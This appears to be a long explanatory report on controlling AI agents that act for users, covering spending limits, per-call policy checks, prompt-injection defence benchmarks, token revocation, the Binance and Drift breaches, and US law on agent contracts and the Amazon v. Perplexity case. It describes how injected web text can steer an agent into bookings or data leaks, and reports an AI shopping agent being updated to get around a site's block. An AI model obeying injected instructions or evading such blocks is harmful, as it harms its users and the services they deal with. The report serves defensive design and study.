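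However, most limits on actions have to apply to someone. The airline can't enforce "at most $400 a day" unless it knows whose spending to add up. *MAGIQ* (2026), a proposed system for governing agents, keeps a separate counter for each pair of registered agents and sets it to the smaller of their budgets. Identity can also determine whether an action is acceptable. A request to cancel booking 3 is fine from Dana's agent but not from Omar's, even though the requests have the same contents.

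The identity industry has accepted part of the criticism. *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts by GLEIF, the FIDO Alliance and others to close the gap between identity and authority, partly by adding human approval.

As critics say, identity isn't enough, but the airline still needs it to apply most of its rules, although a pseudonym will often do. The term "verifying intent" also overstates what the airline can do, because it can't observe what Dana wants and can only compare the request with a record of what she allowed.

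### Spending and rate limits

The simplest defence is to limit how much an agent can spend or how many requests it can make. This doesn't require the airline to detect an attack, and it works equally well against mistakes.

A limit on total spending is harder to enforce when several agents share it, as with the two booking agents that could each buy Dana a $380 ticket. Even if a system tracks their combined spending, both agents may check the balance before either pays and find $400 available. Zhou and Zhang solve this by checking the balance and reserving the money in one indivisible step. The first agent reserves $380, which leaves $20, and the second agent's request fails.

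A timeout can also leave the agent unsure whether its purchase went through. Ordinary software retries with the same request number, so the service can recognise the repeat and avoid charging twice. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its plan instead. If the assistant tries a different flight, the airline will see a new purchase with a new number. The reservation should therefore stay in place until the airline confirms what happened to the first purchase.

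Whoever enforces a spending limit has to see all the spending it covers. An airline can enforce a limit on its own flights, but a limit that also covers hotels needs a bank, a wallet or the agent's operator to enforce it.

### Checking each call's arguments

A service can also check the details, or arguments, of each tool call. The airline's policy for Dana's assistant might be:

```text
search_flights:  allow
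book_flight:     allow if the price is at most $400
                 and the passenger is the account holder;
                 otherwise ask the customer
cancel_booking:  ask the customer
anything else:   refuse
```

This would stop the ticket in the attacker's name. The airline could get the $400 limit from a mandate, a rich authorization request or a setting in Dana's account.

The July 2026 version of MCP puts the tool's name in a request header, so a gateway can apply stricter rules to `cancel_booking` than to `search_flights` without reading the rest of the request. But the price and passenger are in the body, so some component still has to read the body to check them.

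Limits can also disappear on the way to the service. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the system records this correctly. It then issues a credential that only says the agent may send mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and delivers the summary to Bob. To prevent this, if P is the set of effects the user approved and E is the set that the credentials and checks allow, then:

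E ⊆ P

The scope `bookings:create` breaks this rule by itself, because it has no price limit. The policy above restores Dana's $400 limit.

The policy also has to describe each tool accurately. If the airline changes `book_flight` so that it adds travel insurance by default, a rule that checks only the fare will miss the extra charge. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of all its possible effects, which developers would have to update whenever the tool changes.

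### Limits on combinations

Sometimes each action is acceptable but the combination isn't. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) gives the examples of an agent copying a contact's phone number into calendar notes or sending payment results to an outside service. The agent may have permission to read from the source and write to the destination, but not to move that information from one to the other.

The "Rule of Two" limits such combinations by allowing an agent at most two of three properties in one session: reading untrusted material, having access to sensitive data, and being able to communicate externally or change something. An outsider has no easy way to give instructions to an agent that reads no untrusted material. An agent without sensitive data has little to leak, and one that can't communicate externally can't send the data anywhere.

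*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a way to enforce this. Once an agent has read untrusted material, its session is labeled untrusted. The label remains even if the agent later loses access to the source, because the text may still be in its memory. Any sub-agents inherit the label. Only a new task from the owner can clear it, so the agent can't remove it by starting a new session.

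The rule is hard to follow on Dana's trip, because the assistant reads web pages, knows her passport number and can make bookings. The operator could have the search agent read the web without her passport number and let the assistant accept only flight numbers it can look up with the airline. This would keep most injected text away from the assistant, though a dishonest page could still affect which flight the search agent recommends.

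The airline can apply such limits only to the actions it sees. If the assistant reads a malicious email and then makes a booking, the airline sees only the booking. The operator can more easily monitor the whole session, but its labels stop working when data passes to an agent outside its control.

### Delays, refunds and receipts

A service can delay actions that are hard to reverse. The airline might notify Dana immediately but hold her seat and fare for two hours before charging her. If the assistant has picked the wrong date, she can cancel in that time without needing a refund. The airline can also restrict refunds to the card that paid, so that an attacker who manipulates the assistant can't redirect the money.

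The airline should send the receipt somewhere the agent can't interfere with it. If the agent manages Dana's inbox, injected text could lead it to delete the airline's email, so a notification in the airline's app would be safer. The airline should also require Dana's approval before an agent changes her contact details.

Delays are less useful for urgent purchases, and they can cost the airline money because it can't sell the seat to anyone else in the meantime. Refunds can't undo a leak of information, such as the assistant sending Dana's passport number to a stranger.

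### How well do defences work in tests?

Researchers often test defences on AgentDojo. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), it has 97 tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel booking, and 629 security test cases. The main measures are the share of attacks that succeed and the share of tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack.

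Several defences work inside the agent. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it. Another method repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task. A classifier looks for injected instructions. With a tool filter, a model chooses the tools for a task before the agent starts.

*NOMOS* (2026) compared some of these on one part of AgentDojo, where 46.5% of attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results for 76 test tasks from logs of earlier runs. *AutoDojo* tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a newer model. The results varied widely:

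| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Change in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AgentDojo suite | Repeating the request | 31.9% | Almost none |
| One AgentDojo suite | Tool filter | 11.8% | −20.8 points |
| 76 test tasks | Repeating the request | 25.4% | +15.8 points |
| 76 test tasks | Classifier | 7.9% | −25.0 points |
| 76 test tasks | Tool filter | 6.5% | +2.6 points |
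| AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-Pro | PIGuard | 0.0% of fixed attacks; 8.2% of generated attacks | −35.1 points |

Spotlighting did worse than repeating the request in both tests that included it, with success rates of 36.5% and 40.2%. The tool filter greatly reduced attacks in both, but it made the agent much worse at its tasks in one test and no worse in the other. *NOMOS* attributes the loss in its test to the filter removing tools that the agent needed. Operators should therefore test a filter on their own tasks before relying on it.

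Testing only with known attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. The PIGuard filter stopped every fixed attack, but *AutoDojo* then generated new ones, and 8.2% of them succeeded. That is a higher rate than the fixed attacks achieved against the same model with no defence.

The airline can't install any of these defences in Dana's assistant or verify that the travel company uses them. Checks on each call are more relevant because a service can run them itself. *NOMOS* converts written policies into such checks and recommends them for systems that can't tolerate any successful injection. The success rate on ordinary tasks was 8.3 percentage points lower with these checks, but that is a difference of only four runs out of 48, so the true reduction could be quite different.

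*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested limits on budgets, permissions and combinations of actions, assuming that the attacker already controlled the model. The researchers inserted the attacker's tool call directly rather than trying to trick the model into making it. This is a better test for a service, which can't know how well a stranger's agent resists manipulation. Some attacks got past the limits. In four cases, 22% of those the paper analyses, the policy didn't list the dangerous combination of actions, so the system had no rule to enforce.

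These tests measure how well the defences resist attackers, not how often they would catch an honest mistake or a bad guess about what the user meant.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the company's account:

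1. In June, an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a malicious copy of a common programming tool. Binance replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded a second engineer to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. It contained malware.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that computer to access the AI tool, and through it they took over the computers of the first engineer and a third one.
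4. On 29 October, they used the third engineer's computer and a token stolen from the first to deploy a program that drained Binance's wallets.

Five wallets sent the attackers 233 million units of the currency XRP in four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that Binance suspended withdrawals and got about $2.85 billion frozen, but unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours.

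Neither report explains how the AI tool gave the attackers control of other computers, so it isn't clear whether they used prompt injection. But the case shows the same weakness, because Binance's systems let in people using genuine access they had no right to.

People disagree about how much AI mattered in the theft. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said afterward that AI is "making hacking so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026), but this general claim doesn't show that these attackers used AI themselves. Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (2026) blames employees' "vibe coding", which means having AI write their software. That doesn't fit the first two steps of the attack, which relied on a malicious advertisement and a fake job interview.

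Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes nearly the opposite view to Zhao. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new part of the attack was the use of the victim's AI tool. He says the other steps, such as reusing stolen credentials and exploiting an overly broad deployment permission, were familiar and "none of it required a model".

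Segal's account fits the published details better, but AI may also have contributed indirectly. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year's AI Push* reports that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, said the company had loosened some staff permissions while adopting AI that year. She didn't say whether the attackers used any of those permissions. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls, and strengthened the risk controls on its wallets. A limit on how much a wallet can send per hour would have reduced the loss regardless of how the attackers got in, although an exchange that handles large withdrawals would have to set it high.

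## How is an agent's access withdrawn?

Revocation is the withdrawal of a credential or grant before it expires. Dana might want to disconnect the travel assistant because it booked the wrong date, or the airline might want to because someone has stolen the assistant's tokens. Either can cancel its access at the authorization server within seconds. But if the airline's MCP server doesn't check with the authorization server, the assistant can keep working until its token expires.

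### What there is to revoke

An agent usually depends on several credentials, and revoking one can leave others working:

| If someone revokes | These may still work |
|---|---|
| The access token | The refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for a new access token |
| The refresh token | Access tokens the assistant already has |
| Dana's grant to the assistant | Access tokens that a service accepts without asking the issuer |
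| The assistant's own identity | Bearer tokens it has already obtained, and the agents it created |
| The search agent's credentials | The assistant, which can hire another search agent |

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), also known as RFC 7009, defines the standard way for a client to cancel a token. Servers that follow it must be able to revoke refresh tokens and should be able to revoke access tokens. When a client revokes a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those from the same grant. When a client revokes an access token, the server can choose whether to cancel the refresh token too. To end the assistant's access, the travel company should therefore revoke the refresh token.

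The effect of revoking a token still varies between companies. At the email service Resend, revoking the refresh token stops every token issued under the same grant, according to Resend's *Revoke Token*. At the printing service ezeep, access tokens cannot be revoked but expire within an hour, according to the company's *Token Revocation*. The client is not allowed to use the token during that time, but a dishonest client still could. If Dana connected the assistant twice, she may have two grants, and Ping Identity's */oauth2/token/revoke* tells developers to revoke the tokens from each grant separately.

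An RFC 7009 request has to come from the client that received the token, so it is little use against a dishonest assistant. Dana would instead remove the assistant from the list of connected applications in her airline account, if the airline offers one.

The airline can also block the assistant's client ID, which cuts off all of the travel company's customers at once. If the travel company's agents share one API key, the airline can't stop one agent without stopping the others.

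### How a service finds out

The methods of ending access early demand different amounts of work from the service:

| Method | What the airline's MCP server has to do |
|---|---|
| Expiry | Check the time in each token |
| Token revocation (RFC 7009) | Look tokens up with the issuer; otherwise it won't find out |
| Introspection (RFC 7662) | Send the token to the issuer and act on the answer |
| Status list | Download a list from time to time and look up each token |
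| Shared Signals and CAEP | Register for notices, receive them and act on them |

Letting an agent's access expire requires less cooperation than any other way of withdrawing it. The authorization server issues short-lived tokens and stops renewing them once Dana withdraws her consent. Kasselman and colleagues describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation.

Introspection gives a more current answer. In the method that Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defined, the MCP server sends the token to the authorization server. For a revoked token, it gets this reply:

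```json
{"active": false}
```

The reply should give no reason, so that it doesn't reveal the issuer's internal records. The MCP server may cache a positive reply to save time, but it will then accept a revoked token until the cached reply expires.

A status list lets the service check many tokens with one download. In Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, each token contains the address of a list and a position in it:

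```json
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 81726,
    "uri": "https://login.airline.example/status/1"
  }
}
```

The list is a compressed, signed string of bits. At one bit per token, a list for a million tokens takes 125,000 bytes before compression. The MCP server downloads it, checks the signature and reads the bit at position 81726. A 0 means the token is valid and a 1 means it isn't. Lists with more bits per token can also mark a token as suspended, so the airline could pause the assistant's access while Dana looks into a strange booking.

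The issuer can't tell from a download which token the service is checking. This privacy matters little when the airline runs both systems, but it matters more with an outside login provider, which could otherwise track which services a person's agents use. In November 2026, the specification was with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication as a standard.

With all these methods, the service has to check. Under the Shared Signals Framework, the sender pushes a notice to the service instead. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the types of notice. Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, include notices for a revoked session, a changed credential, a change to a token's contents and a change in risk level. If Dana's employer ended the assistant's session, its identity provider might send the airline this signed message:

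```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.employer.example",
  "aud": "https://mcp.airline.example/signals",
  "jti": "...",
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "sub_id": {
    "format": "opaque",
    "id": "assistant-session-88"
  },
  "events": {
    ".../caep/event-type/session-revoked": {
      "event_timestamp": 1796471998
    }
  }
}
```

The airline has to know which tokens belong to `assistant-session-88`. If a notice identified only Dana, the airline might also end her own session on its website, and if it identified only her laptop, the airline could miss an assistant running in the cloud. According to *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025), the Shared Signals framework lets senders and receivers negotiate the kinds of event, the subjects and the delivery method. CAEP's standard list of credential types includes passwords, certificates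 and security keys but not OAuth tokens, although two companies can agree to add a type.

Kasselman and colleagues require the receiver of a notice to stop using cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid. This applies to agents as well as services, since an agent may have cached tokens for the agents it works with.

The OpenID Foundation (2025) announced the final specifications in September 2025 and listed Apple, IBM and Okta among the adopters. A further profile for making different companies' CAEP products work together isn't finished. According to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026), reviewers found problems, and in September 2026 the working group decided to revise the text and restart the review. For now, an airline can't assume that every employer's identity provider will send notices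 the airline can use.

### How many calls get through after revocation?

Suppose an agent makes two calls a second, and Dana revokes its access at a random moment without anyone telling the service. If tokens last for T seconds, the current one has on average T/2 seconds left. At a rate of v calls a second, the expected number of further calls is:

v × T/2

If an agent makes 2 calls per second and its access is withdrawn halfway through its token's lifetime, a service that accepts the token until it expires will allow 2 × 3,600/2 = 3,600 further calls with a 60-minute token, or 2 × 300/2 = 300 with a 5-minute token. If the service instead checks with the issuer and caches each answer for 60 seconds, the agent can make at most 2 × 60 = 120 further calls.

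Better protection means more work for the issuer:

| Arrangement | Further calls, average | Further calls, maximum | Renewals or checks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 3,600 | 7,200 | 1 |
| 5-minute token | 300 | 600 | 12 |
| Check cached for 60 seconds | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Check on every call | About 0 | About 0 | 7,200 |

With 5-minute tokens, the search company's 5,000 instances would need 60,000 renewals an hour, or about 17 a second. Checking every call would take 10,000 requests a second. A status list that the service downloads once a minute would need only 60 downloads an hour for all 5,000 instances, though the issuer also takes time to publish a change.

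These figures assume that the authorization server refuses to renew the token. If someone revokes only the access token, the agent can use its refresh token to get new access tokens indefinitely.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) gives a more general limit of v × (TTL + δ) calls after revocation, where v is the agent's call rate, TTL is how long the service may rely on old information, and δ is how long news of the revocation takes to arrive. If a push notice takes three seconds and the service acts on it immediately, an agent making two calls a second can make at most six more. If the notice never arrives, the agent can continue until its token expires, so push notices work best with short-lived tokens.

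Frequent checks also make the service depend on the issuer. If the airline's authorization server is down for half an hour, agents with 5-minute tokens stop working within 5 minutes, while about half of those with 60-minute tokens keep working throughout. A service that checks every call has to choose immediately between refusing every call and accepting tokens it can't check.

The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, because one fraudulent refund does more damage than 3,600 fare searches. The airline could accept 5-minute tokens for searches and check with the issuer before each booking, cancellation or refund. If one call in a thousand is a booking, this adds only about seven checks an hour for each agent.

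### Ending one path through a delegation chain

Under OAuth Token Exchange, revoking the assistant's token doesn't automatically revoke the token of the search agent it hired. An authorization server can revoke every token derived from the assistant's, which is called a cascade, but this can remove access that someone else legitimately granted.

Suppose Dana also has a calendar assistant. Both of her assistants allow the same search agent to look up flights for her, and the search agent uses a fare-history agent:

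```text
Dana -> travel assistant   -> search agent -> fare-history agent
Dana -> calendar assistant -> search agent
```

If Dana revokes the travel assistant's access, a full cascade also stops the search and fare-history agents, so the calendar assistant can no longer look up flights. Under VERA, only the travel assistant loses access, because the search and fare-history agents still have authority from Dana through the calendar assistant.

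Let G be the graph of all delegations, and reach(G) the set of agents with at least one path of authority from Dana. If she withdraws delegation e, the agents that should lose access are:

reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except". The result contains every agent that had access before but has no path left without e.

When several delegations are revoked at once, their effects must be calculated together. If the travel assistant and the calendar assistant both stop using the search agent, the search agent loses all its authority, but removing either delegation alone would leave every agent with access. A system that calculated the two effects separately and combined them would therefore revoke nothing. The correct method removes both delegations from the graph first and then looks for agents without a path. In tests on random graphs, calculating the effects separately missed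 at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

A cascade can also fail to reach agents that belong to other companies. If the search agent belongs to the travel company and the fare-history agent to another firm, a cascade that covers only the travel company's systems will leave the fare-history agent running.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on records from 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another source of authority, VERA always preserved its access, while a full cascade always removed it. This result follows from the definitions, so it mainly shows that the software works. How often agents share helpers matters more. Agents shared helpers in 13 of the 25 combinations, but the researchers had designed the test workflows themselves. They also examined 28 open-source applications and found that 31 of 47 workflow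 graphs had at least one step with more than one predecessor. These graphs come from program code and don't record who granted authority to whom, so they are only indirect evidence of sharing.

VERA lets a service check the result from signed records without contacting a central authority. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the check took a median of 0.46 seconds, and a service has to run it only once per revocation, not on every call. VERA doesn't notify services of a revocation, so it still needs something like Shared Signals. It also assumes that any one remaining path of approval is enough for an agent to keep its access. That would be wrong if both assistants had to approve the search agent, because losing either approval should then end its access.

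Preserving the other path makes sense if Dana has stopped using the travel assistant. But if the search agent's own key has leaked, the airline should revoke all of that agent's access, however many people authorised it.

### Tokens that an agent narrowed offline

Offline narrowing makes revocation harder because the issuer may not know the new token exists. With a capability token such as Biscuit, the assistant can create 20 narrower tokens for 20 agents without telling the airline, so the airline has no list of those tokens to cancel.

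If 20 agents hold tokens narrowed from the same original grant, revoking that grant stops all 20. Each narrowed token contains the grant, so a service can refuse any token that begins with it. To stop only one agent, the service needs a separate identifier for each link in the delegation chain and a place to check that link's status.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* proposes that a service accept a request only if every grant in the chain is valid and the revocation information is recent enough. But checking a chain of six grants might require information from six companies, so the service would lose much of the convenience of checking tokens offline. Giving tokens short lifetimes is simpler, and is sufficient if the damage an agent can do before its token expires is acceptable.

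### Tasks that have already started

Revoking a credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already sent. Zhou and Zhang argue that the effect of revocation has to depend on how far the action has progressed. For Dana's booking, the possibilities are:

| State of the booking | Effect of revocation | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant hasn't sent the request | The airline refuses it once it knows of the revocation | Nothing |
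| The request is in the airline's queue | It may still go through | A second check before the airline carries it out |
| The assistant sent the request but got no reply | Prevents a retry | A query to find out whether the first attempt worked |
| The booking is complete | None | A cancellation or refund |

Services can easily overlook requests that are already queued when access is withdrawn. Suppose the airline lets the assistant schedule a ticket purchase for Thursday night. If the airline checks the token on Monday and stores only the booking details, it will charge Dana on Thursday even if she disconnects the assistant on Wednesday. It should store a reference to her grant with the queued request and check that the grant is still valid before charging her.

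Revoking an agent's access partway through a task can also leave the task half done. Dana's assistant may have booked her outbound flight but not the return, and it can't cancel the first ticket without access. For a few minutes after revocation, the airline could still let the assistant cancel its own unfinished bookings, but not if Dana suspects an attack. In that case, the airline should show her the unfinished bookings and let her decide what to do with them.

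Revocation also can't take back information the assistant has already copied. The airline can stop the assistant from reading Dana's itinerary again, but only the travel company can delete the assistant's copy. If the assistant has already sent the itinerary to a hotel, the travel company can't recall the hotel's copy.

### When an employee leaves but the agents continue

Suppose Dana leaves her job while the agents she set up at work are still running. API Evangelist's *Shared Signals Framework* gives the example of a token that lasts an hour and a user who is fired after 40 minutes. At two calls a second, an agent could make 2,400 more calls in the remaining 20 minutes.

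A refresh token could extend the assistant's access for months. Disabling Dana's work login prevents new logins, but it doesn't necessarily cancel refresh tokens that other companies have already issued. Enterprise-Managed Authorization can help if the airline issues no refresh tokens, because the assistant then has to return to the employer's identity provider for a new grant, and the provider can refuse. A CAEP notice could end the access sooner.

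Neither method works on an agent with its own service account or API key, because the agent doesn't depend on Dana's login. Companies have many such credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in businesses, which found 144 for every human identity. Most of these probably belong to ordinary software, but an administrator still has to work out which ones Dana's agents used.

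Stopping every agent Dana created might also interrupt work her colleagues rely on. Her employer should therefore record an owner and a purpose for each agent, and either give it a new owner when she leaves or shut it down. A new owner should grant fresh permissions, because the old ones may allow access that only Dana was supposed to have.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from companies that had connected an AI chat agent called Drift to their other systems. Drift belongs to Salesloft, which sells sales software. The Record explains that companies typically connect it to other systems to track their contacts with customers, including data stored with Salesforce. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* and Google's investigators, the attack went like this:

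1. Between March and June, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where it kept program code. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the company's systems.
2. They entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used these tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

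*Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the stolen data included Amazon keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. The attackers could therefore try to enter systems that had never been connected to Drift.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected. The Hacker News reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected. The actual number could be higher, because a company may not announce a breach or may not know of one.

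Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access, and Drift was removed from AppExchange, Salesforce's marketplace for connected applications. This protected customers who hadn't yet noticed anything wrong, but it also disconnected customers the attack hadn't affected. SecurityWeek reports that the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft resumed on 7 September.

Cutting off Salesforce wasn't enough, however. On 28 August, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) warned that the attackers had also taken tokens for other connections, including Drift Email, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Customers then had to find each service they had linked to Drift, revoke access there too, and replace any passwords and keys in the exported data.

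Shorter-lived access tokens would have done little to stop this, because the attackers also had refresh tokens. The exposure calculation covers only the time after someone revokes access, but the attackers had at least ten days before that. In ten days, an agent making two calls a second would make about 1.7 million. Detecting the theft sooner would have helped far more than cutting token lifetimes from an hour to five minutes.

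The attackers took the tokens from the cloud environment where Salesloft kept them, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they manipulated the chat agent itself. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained why the tokens were there.

Revoking credentials also doesn't protect the ones that replace them. In the Binance theft, the company cancelled and replaced an engineer's credentials after the first infection, but the attackers got in again.

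## What follows when an agent accepts or breaks a site's terms?

Some companies ban AI agents from their sites in their terms of use. In the United States, an agent's click can bind the person it acts for, even to terms that nobody read. If the agent then breaks those terms, the company can block it or close the person's account. Suing the agent's maker is harder. In August 2026, a federal appeals court found that the main US anti-hacking law probably doesn't cover a company whose agent works inside the user's own browser.

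### Can a click by software bind a person?

Suppose Dana's assistant finds a cheap fare on an airline she has never used. It opens an account in her name, ticks a box marked "I agree to the terms of use" and buys the ticket.

Two US laws make it hard for Dana to escape the contract on the grounds that software made it. The first is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The airline's booking system is an electronic agent too, so the section applies to Dana's purchase. The drafters mostly had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but in their commentary they foresaw AI that acts autonomously and left courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

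The second is the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under this law, a court can't reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition leaves room for argument. Under UETA, a click is attributable to Dana if it was her act, and the airline can prove that in any way. UETA's commentary treats a program as a tool and holds its user responsible for the results. Dana asked for a flight and needed an account to buy one, so a court would probably treat the click as hers. The airline would have a weaker case if hidden text on a web page had led the assistant to enrol her in a paid travel club. The travel company also uses the assistant, in that it runs the software, and neither law makes clear how to divide responsibility between the company and Dana.

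### Notice when no person reads the page

Even if Dana has a contract with the airline, it may not include every term the airline has published. Section 14 leaves that question to ordinary contract law, under which people can be bound by terms they didn't read if they had a fair chance to read them. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, applied a two-part test. Unless the visitor actually knew the terms, the site must give reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the visitor must do something that clearly shows agreement, such as clicking a button. The court found that a notice in tiny grey text wasn't conspicuous enough.

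Judges developed this test for human eyes. An agent that reads a page's code finds a link in tiny grey text as easily as one in large blue text, while an agent that works from screenshots may overlook it. A court could deal with this in at least three ways:

- It could ask whether a reasonable person looking at the page would have noticed the terms, and ignore what the agent did.
- It could treat whatever the agent read as if Dana had read it.
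- It could require that Dana herself received notice.

Requiring notice to Dana fits poorly with section 14, which allows contracts that no individual reviewed. Treating the agent's reading as hers extends the law on human agents, which often attributes an employee's knowledge to the employer, but US agency law doesn't regard a computer program as that kind of agent. Asking what a reasonable person would have noticed changes existing rules the least and seems the most likely outcome, but the law is unsettled.

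A company that runs an agent may find it harder to claim that it didn't know a site's terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio's software queried a database of domain names every day, and each answer came with terms of use. Verio argued that it had never agreed to them, but the appeals court sided with Register.com because Verio kept sending queries when it knew the terms. An airline could make a similar argument against a travel company if it sent the company its terms by letter and the company's own machines kept visiting the site.

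### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Like the US laws, it prevents courts from rejecting a contract just because no person reviewed what an automated system did. It is more explicit than the US laws about who is responsible for the system's actions. The parties can agree how to attribute them. If they don't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

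Under the Model Law, but not section 14, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Suppose the assistant accepts terms that charge Dana $5,000 for using an agent. She could argue that she had no reason to expect the charge and that the airline must have realised she didn't expect it. In the United States, she would have to rely on general doctrines such as mistake or unconscionability, which lets courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms. The Model Law has force only in countries that have enacted it.

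### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

The leading US case on agents that break a site's rules is *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant. A user logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy a product, and the Assistant then works inside that user's account, much as Dana's assistant did when she let it use her browser.

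Amazon's Conditions of Use, as quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*, banned "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools" and the use of account information for a third party's benefit. Amazon told Perplexity that agents in its store had to act transparently, but Perplexity's Assistant didn't identify itself. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that would have revealed the Assistant and let Amazon block it.

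According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customers' accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon said it then contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. On 31 October it sent its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), which accused Perplexity of breaking federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and it sued in November.

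On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. According to Mondaq, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. The judge thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the ban never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on the day it was due to start.

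### Why the appeals court lifted the injunction

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that allows both criminal charges and civil lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to do, and obtained information. Amazon also had to prove that the access caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

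On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Amazon would probably fail to prove access. Its reasoning went as follows:

1. To access a computer means to enter it. The court took this from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision.
2. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon's.
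3. The Assistant can't itself be the one accessing Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is only a tool.
4. The user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help. Perplexity doesn't enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.
5. Amazon's claim against Perplexity is therefore unlikely to succeed.

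The court reached the same result under California's anti-hacking law. That law defines access more broadly, but the court held that it still concerns the person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

The most debatable premise is that the user, not Perplexity, operates the Assistant. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers play an active role by directing the Assistant inside protected parts of the site. If a customer asks only for "cheap running socks", Perplexity's software chooses which pages to open and which buttons to press, so calling the Assistant a tool doesn't settle whether the customer or Perplexity is operating it.

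The court supported its reading with the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access. That concern is a good reason to read the law narrowly, but it is not evidence about who controls the Assistant.

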